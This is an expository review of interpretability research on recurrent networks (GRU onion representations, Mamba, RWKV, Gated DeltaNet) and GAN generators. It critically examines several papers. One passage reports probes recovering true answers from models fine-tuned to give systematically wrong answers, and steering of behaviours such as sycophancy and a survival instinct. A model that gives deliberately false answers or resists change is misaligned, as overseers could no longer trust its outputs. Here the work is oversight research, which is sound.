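An LSTM's gates can hide a stored value or shrink an edit, but a probe on the right vector at the right step may still find the value along some direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a recurrent network where even such a probe fails. They present it as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that all features are directions.

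### The network and its task

The network is a GRU, the type that Chen and Liu used for most of their world models. Its full equations are:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$

$$u_t = \tanh\big(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h\big)$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate $u_t$. The update gate $z_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters the state, so the old value stays when the gate is closed. (In Chen and Liu's formula, $z_t$ is instead the share of the old state that is kept.) Csordás and colleagues preferred the GRU to the more common LSTM because it has one state to edit instead of two.

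The network reads a random sequence of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, followed by a marker. It must then repeat the sequence, receiving each token it produces as its next input. When the marker arrives, everything the network has kept about the sequence is in one vector, $h_L$. The aim of the experiment is to find out how that vector is organised.

They trained GRUs of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 units, on a million sequences, with five runs per size. The smallest networks repeated 95 percent of the test sequences without a mistake, and the next size up repeated 97 percent. Networks with 128 or more units were essentially perfect.

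### A subspace for each position, or for each pair

Csordás and colleagues tested the obvious hypothesis that $h_L$ stores the token at each position in a separate linear subspace. They used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that first learns where to patch. It learns a rotation of the state space and assigns each rotated axis to one position or to none, while the GRU's weights stay fixed.

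Suppose the network reads "x d y c" in one run and "b q a r" in another. If the slots exist, copying the slots for positions 1 and 3 from the second run into the first should make the network produce "b d a c". This swap always worked in networks with 1,024 units, but it worked only 18 percent of the time with 256 units and almost never with 128 or fewer.

The second guess was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. A network that receives its own output as input could then look up the pair that begins with the token it has just produced and output the other token. Pairs can't be the whole mechanism, because the networks also handle sequences in which a repeated token begins two different pairs. Under this guess, changing one token meant replacing both pairs that contain it. The edit succeeded 97 percent of the time in networks with 256 units but only 1 percent of the time in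 those with 48 or 64, so the guess didn't explain how the smallest networks store sequences.

### One set of directions at different scales

The update gates gave a clue to how the networks stored the sequence. In the largest network, each unit's gate closed abruptly, and different units' gates closed at different positions. If a unit's gate is fully open up to the third token and closed afterwards, the unit holds only the third token, so a group of such units forms a slot for that token. In the 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together.

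To see what gradual closing does, write out the final state, starting from $h_0 = 0$:

$$h_L = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \Big(\prod_{s=j+1}^{L} (1 - z_s)\Big) \odot z_j \odot u_j$$

If a unit's gate falls from 0.9 to 0.3 to 0.1 over three tokens, the tokens' candidates have final weights of 0.57, 0.27 and 0.1, so the earliest token has the largest weight. A gate that stayed at 0.5 would give weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, with the largest on the latest token. A falling gate can therefore mark each position by a scale, and the network can use the same directions for a token wherever it occurs.

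Decimal digits work the same way. The sequence 3, 7, 2 can be stored as the single number 3.72, where each digit's position determines its scale. Changing the 7 to a 5 means adding $(5 - 7) \times 0.1 = -0.2$, which gives 3.52. This edit requires knowing the old digit. Adding −0.2 to 3.12 gives 2.92, which changes the first digit as well.

No linear probe can detect whether the second digit is a 7. A linear score on a single number only rises or only falls as the number increases, so if 2.72 and 4.72 both score above the threshold, 3.52 must too because it lies between them, even though its second digit is 5. Patching along the only available direction replaces all three digits at once.

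Csordás and colleagues built a toy version of the network in which the state is a sum of token vectors with weights 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. No linear probe on this state can reliably detect an *a* in second place, however many dimensions the state has. A linear probe gives each token a score and adds the scores up with those weights. To tell that "bab" has an *a* in second place and "bbb" does not, the probe must score *a* above *b*. But then "abb" scores even higher than "bab", since its *a* has weight 1 instead of 0.4, and the probe wrongly reports an *a* in second place. The argument is exact only for the toy version, since the units of a trained GRU may use different scales.

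The tokens are still easy to read in order. The weights after the first add up to less than 0.67, so the first token dominates the sum and an ordinary linear output layer can pick it out. The network outputs that token, receives it back as input and subtracts it, and then the second token dominates. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. All five training runs of the toy version solved the task perfectly.

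### Editing and reading the onion

To test whether real GRUs work this way, they learned a new vector $E[\cdot]$ for each token and replaced the token $i_j$ at position $j$ with another token $\hat\imath_j$ by computing

$$h' = h_L + s_j \odot \big(E[\hat\imath_j] - E[i_j]\big), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

The vectors $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ contain one learned number per unit. The edit is the same as the digit edit, but with token vectors in place of digits and a learned scale in place of 0.1. When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which rules out exponential decay, accuracy was only 21 percent. With the scale learned freely, the edit worked on every size of network, as the last column shows.

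| Units | Sequences repeated correctly | Edit: subspace per position | Edit: subspace per pair | Edit: shared directions, scaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The columns are not quite comparable, because the test of position subspaces replaced about half the tokens at once, while the other two tests replaced one at a time. But this difference can't explain the gap, because the pair edit also had the easier task of replacing one token at a time and still failed on the small networks.

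Probes on $h_L$ gave similar results. For the 64-unit GRUs, a linear probe predicting the whole sequence at once was right 1 percent of the time, and a nonlinear one (an MLP) was right 4 percent of the time. A probe that found the dominant token, subtracted its scaled vector and repeated the procedure reached 97 percent. The information was therefore in $h_L$, but a nonlinear probe recovered it reliably only when it also decoded the tokens in the right order. With 1,024 units, the linear probe was right 99 percent of the time.

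### Size, feedback and the reach of the counterexample

The larger GRUs are just as recurrent but have linear subspaces, so recurrence alone does not produce the onion. Csordás and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller GRUs' limited number of dimensions. Nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 combinations, which a linear code has to keep apart in 48 or 64 dimensions. The onion needs only 30 directions and a set of scales.

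A control experiment shows that limited space only partly explains the onion code. GRUs with 64 units still solved the task perfectly when they were trained with a blank token as input at every step of the repetition, instead of their own output. In these networks, the pair-subspace edit worked 95 percent of the time, up from 1 percent, while the onion edit's success rate fell to 41 percent. Sixty-four dimensions are therefore enough for a linear code. The small networks used the onion when they were short of space and also received each token they had produced as input, which let them peel it.

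The onion therefore suits a sequence that the network will read back in order, but it would be a poor memory for a task that needs the fifth item without the first four. The scales also shrink quickly. In the toy version, the ninth token has a weight of about 0.0007. The number format limits how small the scales can get, although the trained GRUs still worked with 16-bit numbers. Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs and other gated networks, and perhaps transformers, can learn the same code, but they tested only GRUs, and only on this one artificial task.

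Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list the onion as the only recurrent counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis, alongside the rings and spirals that others have found in transformers. They also argue that a claim about linearity means little until one specifies the model, the place in it, the feature and the data. Their best illustration is a transformer trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 percent. The same caution applies to the onion, because the small GRUs do not represent "the token at position 2" as a direction, but their linear output layer does read "the token due next" at every step.

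One counterexample is enough to refute the strong hypothesis, and this one holds up. It is much weaker evidence about how often large models do anything similar. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call the onion "patently non-linear" but know of no pretrained large language model in which a variable with a demonstrated causal role has a nonlinear representation. Geiger also co-wrote the onion paper. The rings for days and months don't count as nonlinear here, because a ring lies in an ordinary two-dimensional subspace.

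### Can a nonlinear edit prove too much?

The bottom row of the table indicates that a successful edit doesn't prove how a network stores something, since an edit can work with a description that is only roughly right. At 1,024 units, the position subspaces explain the network perfectly, yet the onion edit also works 94 percent of the time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the gates in all their networks close as the sequence goes on, so a mix of decay rates across units can imitate the abrupt closing in the large networks.

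*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for causal abstraction, the approach behind distributed alignment search. Under causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. The comparison requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The paper proves that if the map may be any invertible function, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every output can be reached from every layer. Roughly speaking, the input can then be recovered from the activations, so one can build a map that matches each intervention on the algorithm to an activation that gives the required output.

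Their experiments went further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. They asked untrained language models to name the recipient in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm had one internal variable, the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, interventions on these random networks matched the algorithm 100 percent of the time, and because the networks were untrained, the match came from the map.

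But the map failed when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training. Geiger and colleagues build their reply on this kind of test. They accept the theorem, and even that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that this explains much. A good explanation should predict what the network does with inputs not used to fit the map, and a contrived map is unlikely to do that.

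The onion edit is much more constrained than an arbitrary map. It has 30 token vectors and four numbers per unit, and it failed on the small GRUs without feedback, so it does not fit every network that solves the task. Csordás and colleagues also tested it on new sequences, though with the same symbols and positions. A harder test would fit the scales on the first six positions and predict the last three. For the small GRUs, I would put more weight on the agreement between separate findings. The gradual gates, the failure of the linear edits and probes, and the need for feedback all suggest the same code.

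Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with one extra unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. Suppose the unit's value is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and the value along a separate direction, which determines the verb's number, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The two singular subjects are then at $(-3, -1)$ and $(3, -1)$. If a researcher patches along the diagonal between the two axes, replacing the man's component with the woman's, the man's state moves to $(0, 2)$. The verb becomes plural, as if gender controlled it, although the model never uses the extra unit.

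Sutter and Yao's group found such spurious features with distributed alignment search in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A perfect score for position subspaces in the 1,024-unit GRU is therefore not conclusive on its own. But its abruptly closing gates show how the subspaces form, and that evidence does not depend on a learned map.

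## Mamba, RWKV and Gated DeltaNet: recurrent memory beside a residual stream

Unlike transformers, LSTMs and GRUs carry a fixed-size state from step to step and have no residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. When a transformer tool fails on them, either difference could be the cause. Mamba, RWKV and Gated DeltaNet, three newer language model designs, make it possible to separate the two because they are recurrent but also have a residual stream.

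Mamba, RWKV and Gated DeltaNet are appealing because they handle long text efficiently. A transformer's attention blocks compare each token with every earlier one, so computation grows with the square of the text's length, and the stored vectors of earlier tokens take up more memory as the text gets longer. A recurrent layer avoids both problems because its state stays the same size. Mamba is a state-space model, while RWKV and Gated DeltaNet use forms of linear attention, but their updates are closely related. Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, two families of openly released models, are hybrids that place a few ordinary attention layers among many recurrent ones.

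Let $x_{l,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $l$ and token $t$, and let $S_{l,t-1}$ be what that layer remembers of the earlier tokens. Then

$$x_{l+1,t} = x_{l,t} + f_l(x_{l,t},\, S_{l,t-1})$$

and the layer updates its memory to $S_{l,t}$ for the next token. The sum runs through the layers and the recurrence runs through the text. If the transformer tools need only the sum, they should work about as well here as on transformers. If recurrence itself defeats them, they should fail.

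### Steering, lenses and probes on the residual stream

In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) tested this prediction by repeating three experiments that others had done on transformers, changing as little as possible.

The first experiment tested steering in two pairs of models. It compared a Mamba model of 2.8 billion parameters with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, and a 7-billion-parameter RWKV with Llama 2 of the same size. The steering vectors came from pairs of multiple-choice prompts, one ending with the answer letter that matched a certain behaviour and the other with the opposite letter. One question, for example, asked whether the model would consent to being changed so that it used more slang. Each vector was the average difference between the two prompts' activations at the answer letter.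 The experiment covered seven behaviours, including hallucination, sycophancy and a survival instinct.

Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and at most 0.2 in BTLM. It had almost no effect on some behaviours, such as sycophancy, in either model. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on several behaviours, but more predictably. In Llama 2, stronger steering sometimes had a weaker or opposite effect. For each steering strength, Paulo and colleagues reported the layer with the largest effect, which makes steering look more effective in all four models.

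They also tried steering the memory by adding to it the average difference between the two memories, instead of between the two residual vectors. This worked in both recurrent models. Steering the memory and the stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller effect than the sum of the two, probably because changing the stream already alters what the layers write into memory.

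A memory edit has the practical advantage that it can be made once and left to persist, while ordinary steering adds its vector at every token the model generates. Paulo and colleagues took the difference between RWKV's memory after "Use French." and its memory after "Write in English.", added half of it to the model's memory just before it answered a request for a story about dogs, and got a story in French. They showed a handful of such examples and did not measure how long the effect lasts.

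The second experiment fitted tuned lenses to three sizes of Mamba and to an earlier RWKV. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. The logit lens did badly on Mamba's early layers, where it mostly returned the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to a design choice unrelated to recurrence. These Mamba models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so a vector that has barely changed since the input decodes to the input token.

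The lens needs only layers that normalise their input and then add their output to the stream. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), an earlier version of the study, points out that the original 2017 transformer normalised after the addition instead, and that it is unclear whether the lens would suit it. In this respect, Mamba is closer to current transformers than the original transformer was.

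The third experiment tested whether probes can recover a correct answer from a model trained to give a wrong one. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven classification tasks so that the models answered correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and made systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy Alice examples and tested them on hard Bob examples. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, logistic regression scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM. A simpler probe based on the difference between the two classes' average activations scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM.

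Mamba scored 0.02 to 0.05 below the transformer on a related test, which used the probes' outputs from all layers to detect unusual prompts. One method that works without labels was close to guessing on both models, at 0.54, when its training data mixed Alice and Bob prompts.

Most of the techniques worked on recurrent models without changes, and those that failed usually failed on the transformer too. This is good evidence that these tools depend more on the additive residual stream than on the absence of recurrence. But every probe and lens in the study was applied to the residual stream, and these models also keep information in their recurrent memory.

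### What a token writes into memory

In these models the memory of one attention head is a matrix. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, start from plain linear attention:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The layer computes a key vector $k_t$, a value vector $v_t$ and a query vector $q_t$ from each token. The outer product $v_t k_t^\top$ is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number of $v_t$ times the $j$-th number of $k_t$. Adding this matrix to the memory stores the value under the key. Multiplying the memory by a query retrieves each stored value in proportion to how well its key matches the query.

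Suppose the memory is empty and a token stores the value $(3, 2)$ under the key $(1, 0)$:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query $(1, 0)$ returns $(3, 2)$, the full stored value. The query $(0, 1)$ returns $(0, 0)$, and $(0.6, 0.8)$ returns $(1.8, 1.2)$. If the next token's query is $(0, 1)$, this head adds nothing to the residual stream, and a probe on the head's output cannot detect the value. The value is still intact in the matrix, and a later token can retrieve it. A closed output gate in an LSTM hides a cell value in much the same way, but here the direction of the query determines what is visible.

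A memory whose keys have $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular keys. Once a text needs more, some keys overlap, and a query for one value returns parts of others. Yang and colleagues call these memory collisions. Mamba-2, the second version of Mamba, makes room by shrinking the whole matrix at each step, $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$, with a gate $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. This weakens every stored value equally. DeltaNet instead removes what the memory holds under the current key before it writes. Gated DeltaNet does both:

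$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

The number $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the token writes, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Suppose a second token in the example stores $(1, 1)$ under the same key $(1, 0)$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 1. The query $(1, 0)$ now returns $(1, 1)$, whereas in plain linear attention it would return the sum of the two values, $(4, 3)$.

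An edit to this memory is easier to follow than an edit to an LSTM's state, which also changes the later gates. In Gated DeltaNet the gates and keys depend on the residual stream that enters the layer, not on the layer's memory. For a fixed text, an edit $\delta S$ made at step $t_0$ therefore becomes exactly

$$\delta S_t = \delta S_{t_0} \prod_{s=t_0+1}^{t} \alpha_s \big(I - \beta_s k_s k_s^\top\big)$$

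within that layer. It fades with the gates, and any later token that writes under the same key removes some or all of it. Tracing an output back to the input involves the same chain. *DeltaTrace* (2026) presents a method for assigning each input token a share of a model's output, and in Gated DeltaNet layers it passes an early token's contribution backward through every memory update in between.

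### Patching the lookup

Activation patching carries over easily to these models because it does not depend on the shape of the memory, but a researcher who patches only where transformers store information can draw the wrong conclusion.

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of several architectures on a recall task. A model reads a list of pairs, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", followed by "C", and has to answer "3". The texts used in the study had 32 pairs each and a vocabulary of 8,192. The largest models with ordinary attention assigned the right answer a probability of almost 100 percent, compared with 90 percent for Mamba and 85 percent for DeltaNet.

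Arora and colleagues wanted to find out where the models link a key to its value. They corrupted the key in the text, which made the models fail, then restored the original activation at one token as it entered the second layer. In the attention model, restoring it at the value token recovered the answer. This indicates induction, a two-step procedure known from transformers, in which the first layer attaches each key to the value beside it and the second layer looks the key up. In Mamba, restoring the activation at the value token had no effect, but restoring it at the final query token fully recovered the answer. Mamba seemed to do the whole lookup in its first layer, without an intermediate step.

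Patching inside the layer led to a different conclusion. Before each memory update, Mamba applies a short convolution, which mixes a token with the few tokens before it. Mamba could not learn the task without this convolution, or with one that covered only a single token. When Arora and colleagues patched the convolution's output, they found that in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, the convolution carried the key's information past the value to the next key in the list. Mamba therefore also associates first and retrieves second, but it does both within one layer and stores the association on a token where researchers would not expect to find it in a transformer.

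The location of the association also depends on the task. Arora and colleagues designed a second task in which a key and its value can be some distance apart, as in ordinary sentences. Mamba learned this task even without the convolution, using two layers with the association at the value token, like a transformer. Since all these models were small and the texts artificial, the findings do not show which mechanism a large Mamba uses on real text.

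*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) applied patching to released hybrid models. Earlier work had credited the ordinary attention layers with retrieval and treated the recurrent layers mainly as a way to compress the past. The prompt contained a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, where one attention layer follows every three Gated DeltaNet layers, the answer first became available at layer 19, an attention layer.

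Zeng and colleagues tested what the recurrent layers contribute. They ran the model on two prompts with the same dictionary but different query keys, then copied the output of one block of three recurrent layers from one run to the other, at the last token only. Copying the output of the block just before layer 19 made the model give the other prompt's answer in 99 percent of cases. No other block had this effect. Layer 19's attention also shifted to the other prompt's dictionary entry, which indicates that the recurrent block sets what the attention layer looks up. Replacing the block's recurrent memory also redirected the answer.

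Switching off the same block would not have revealed this, because accuracy stayed at 100 percent. With the block off, layer 19's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers compensated. The same kind of compensation in transformers, known as the hydra effect, also misleads ablation studies. In the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which has less redundancy, removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to 13 percent.

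### Amplifying a bottleneck in Mamba

The evidence for steering the recurrent part of the network is weaker. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (ICML 2026), Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues looked for places where Mamba forces too much information through too few components. In Mamba-130M, they used a statistical decomposition of the weights to pick layer 20. They then recorded activations from that layer's recurrent block and selected those that varied most across texts, treating this variation as a sign that they respond to $\Delta$, which sets how strongly a new token updates the memory.

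They then set each selected activation to zero in turn and measured how much worse the model's next-token predictions became. They multiplied the activations that mattered most by 5 and those that made little difference by 2, factors they had tuned on general text. This scales activations the model already computes, whereas a steering vector adds a direction with a known meaning. Across seven models and six benchmarks, the average score rose by 8.27 percent with no further tuning for each task.

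Several details make this figure hard to rely on. The selection covered 668 of the layer's 768 "subspaces" (768 is also the model's width, so these are probably single dimensions), and the intervention amplified 590 of them, about three quarters of the layer, which is too many for a narrow bottleneck. For Mamba itself, the paper reports an average improvement of 23.32 percent but a largest improvement of 17.5 percent, which is impossible if both are on the same scale. The largest improvement was on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Yet when the paper compared layers on this test, steering layer 20 gave a score of 72.5 percent, the same as without steering, and steering the neighbouring layers lowered the score.

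The long-context results give further reason for doubt, because Sunku Mohan and colleagues cut the inputs of LongBench v2, a benchmark for long documents, to 256 tokens, and Mamba-130M already scored 100 percent on it without steering. The comparison of layers does suggest that layer 20 tolerates amplification better than its neighbours, but the evidence that it is a bottleneck holding the model back is inconsistent.

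### Dictionary entries shaped like a write

A sparse autoencoder for the residual stream has vectors as dictionary entries, but a Gated DeltaNet head writes matrices to its memory. One could flatten a 128 by 128 memory into a vector of 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary autoencoder on it, but each dictionary entry could then be any matrix and might mix many writes.

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives each dictionary entry the same form as a memory write: an outer product $v_i w_i^\top$, where $w_i$ acts as the key and $v_i$ as the value. Each entry therefore needs 256 numbers instead of 16,384. Training is otherwise close to that of a TopK autoencoder. It minimises the error in reconstructing the memory, with at most 32 of 2,048 entries active at once. Most experiments study single heads of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model in its family.

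Because an entry has the same shape as a write, it can take a write's place. At a token where some entry was active, Young replaced the model's own write with the strongest active entry, at its learned strength, and let the model continue. One control deleted the write and inserted nothing, and another inserted a random entry at the same strength. Young measured how far each change moved the model's next-token probabilities from the original ones.

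Inserting the learned entry kept the output closer to the original than deletion did at 92.4 percent of 4,851 positions. The average over 15 heads of one layer was 89.3 percent, so the result was not limited to one well-chosen head. In Mamba-2-370M, which has a different design, the rate was 88.1 percent. Random entries usually did more harm than deletion, so the content of the inserted matrix mattered.

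Still, doing better than deletion is a modest requirement. In layer 9, the typical distance from the original output was 0.40 with the learned entry and 1.09 after deletion, so the entry undid more than half of the damage. It undid less than a third in layer 1, where the distances were 2.07 and 2.82, and in layer 17, where they were 1.82 and 2.58.

Young also derived a formula for the effect of a small added entry on the score of a token:

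$$\Delta \ell_{\mathrm{tok}} \approx G \,\langle w_i, q_t \rangle \,\langle v_i, W_U[\mathrm{tok}] \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for dot products. The factor $G$ is the product of the forget gates since the edit. The term $\langle w_i, q_t \rangle$ measures how well a later query matches the entry's key, and $\langle v_i, W_U[\mathrm{tok}] \rangle$ measures how well the entry's value matches the token's unembedding row. To continue the earlier example, take the entry with value $(3, 2)$ and key $(1, 0)$, three gates of 0.9 and a token whose unembedding row is $(0.5, 0.25)$. The token's score rises by $0.73 \times 1 \times 2 \approx 1.5$ for the query $(1, 0)$ and doesn't change for the query $(0, 1)$.

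This would be the recurrent counterpart of splitting a transformer's output score into contributions, with the decay and the query as two extra factors. The formula ignores what later layers do to the value and assumes no later token overwrites the entry's key. In one head of the 0.8B model, it accounted for 98 percent of the variation in measured score changes. The main text states that the formula has no fitted parameters. But the appendix describes $G$ as a number fitted by least squares for each combination of prompt, entry and token, which makes the 98 percent much weaker evidence for the formula.

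A separate experiment used the formula to choose a direction that should raise a given token's score. The score rose in 84.6 percent of 2,000 trials, but the formula predicted the size of the change poorly, with a correlation of only 0.16 between predicted and measured values.

Writing such a direction into three consecutive positions, at three times the strength of the model's own writes, could also change the generated text. For target words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share of continuations containing the word rose from 33.3 to 100 percent. Across all four groups of target words, it rose from 8.3 to 25 percent. Since the first group made up 300 of the 1,200 trials, it accounts for the full 25 percent, and no continuation in the other three groups contained its target word.

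### Where the replacement fails

Young ran the replacement test on five models, and it succeeded on two.

| Model | Positions tested | Learned entry closer to the original output than deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet) | 4,851 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2-370M | 2,500 | 88.1% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | 395 | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Gated DeltaNet) | 600 | 48% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | 6,591 | 45.3% |

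A result near 50 percent means the learned entry is no better than leaving the write out. The failure on Qwen3.5-4B is the most worrying, because that model has the same architecture as the 0.8B model and is only five times larger. The logit formula also failed on Qwen3.5-4B and on Mamba-2, where it predicted the score changes worse than a constant would. On Mamba-2, 3,600 attempts to make a chosen word appear had no effect.

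In Yang and colleagues' equations, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 both write an outer product and differ in how they erase. This conflicts with Young's account, which explains the successes and failures partly by a contrast between Gated DeltaNet's outer-product write and a "diagonal" update in Mamba-2. It is also unclear whether the special shape of the entries is responsible for the main result. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, a flattened autoencoder whose reconstruction was afterwards reduced to the closest single outer product scored 91.4 percent, against 91.3 percent for the shaped entries on the same positions. The shaped entries did better on Mamba-2, at 82.9 percent against 76.3, in an earlier and smaller test.

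In Qwen3.5-0.8B, 222 entries pointed in a direction somewhat similar to the writes they replaced, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.26, and 94 had almost no similarity. The two groups beat deletion about equally often, at 91.4 and 89.0 percent. An entry can therefore pass the test without resembling the write it replaces, so it is unclear what passing shows about the model's own features.

The dictionary has the usual weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, but more severely. Only 316 of its 2,048 entries ever activated on the validation data. The other 85 percent were dead, well above the usual range even for poorly tuned autoencoders on language models. A different sparsity rule left only 16 dead entries, but about 1,142 were then active at a time, which is hardly sparse. Between dictionaries trained from different random seeds, fewer than 1 percent of entries matched at a cosine similarity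 above 0.9. Paulo and Belrose found much larger overlaps using a looser threshold, but the difference in thresholds probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The proportions of the two groups of entries stayed similar across seeds, so Young treats the groups, rather than the individual entries, as the reproducible finding.

A mismatch between training and test may explain some of the failures. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the accumulated memory, but the test is whether its entries can replace individual writes. For example, the DeltaNet model has no forget gate, so its memory builds up over the whole text. A few entries matched the average direction of the writes almost perfectly (cosine similarity 0.997) but still failed to replace individual writes. In Qwen3.5-4B, the autoencoder had a lower reconstruction error than in the 0.8B model, but its entries still did no better than deletion.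 Young proposes training future dictionaries to match the writes directly.

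## GAN image generators: units that draw objects, and objects never drawn

A GAN trains two networks, a generator and a discriminator, but only the generator is needed to make images afterwards. The GAN may store some of what it learns about the data only in the discriminator, so even a tool that interpreted the generator perfectly would miss it. The recurrent networks don't pose this problem, because everything they learn is stored in the network under study.

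### Two networks and one objective

The generator $G$ turns a random vector $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained both networks on the same objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

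Updates to the discriminator raise this value by moving its output toward 1 for real images and toward 0 for generated ones. They alternate with updates to the generator, which lower the value by raising the discriminator's output for generated images.

For a fixed generator, one can work out the best possible discriminator. An image $x$ contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x) \log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x) \log(1 - D(x))$ to the objective, where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are its densities among real and generated images. This expression is largest at

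$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

If the densities are 0.02 and 0.005, the ideal output is $0.02 / 0.025 = 0.8$. If the generator reproduces the data exactly, the output is 0.5 everywhere.

Suppose that half of the training photographs show a church with people in front and half show an empty church, but the generator draws only empty churches. The discriminator's ideal output is $0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3$ for the empty churches and $0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1$ for those with people. The output of 1 reflects the omission, but it occurs only on images that the generator never makes, and the generator's activations don't need to contain anything about people.

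The generator also gets no direct feedback about the missing people, because its updates depend only on the discriminator's output for generated images. But it does get a low score for empty churches, which it draws too often, and in theory that is enough to correct the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that, with an ideal discriminator, the objective reaches its minimum of $-\log 4 \approx -1.39$ only when the generated images have the same distribution as the data. In the church example the objective is about −0.95, so the generator could still lower it.

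In practice, GANs often leave out part of the data, a failure known as mode collapse or mode dropping. The convergence proof treats both networks as arbitrary functions, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs explains that the result does not carry over to updates of network weights. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, recall an earlier theoretical result that, with a discriminator of finite size, the objective can approach its best value even if the generator produces few distinct images.

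Arora and Zhang then tested real GANs for this using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two have an even chance of sharing a birthday, although a year has 365 days. Similarly, frequent near-duplicates in small batches of generated images indicate a small repertoire. They found that well-known types of GAN had fairly small repertoires. A trained discriminator may therefore miss omissions that the ideal one would detect.

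### Finding names for channels

Researchers who study a language model can label a text before they run the model on it. A generator's input is noise, and nobody can tell from a random vector whether it will produce a tree, so the labels have to come from the finished image. In an early experiment, *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015) used 52 boxes drawn by hand around windows in 150 generated samples. It then fitted a linear probe, a logistic regression on a late layer's activations, to tell window positions from other positions.

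Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, automated the labelling. They studied Progressive GANs, which are stacks of convolutional layers. Each GAN was trained on one type of scene, such as churches or living rooms. Each layer's output replaces the previous layer's, whereas a transformer layer adds its output to a running sum. The later layers compute the whole image from one layer's activations, so those activations must contain information about every visible object. Bau and colleagues wanted to know whether that information is in identifiable channels.

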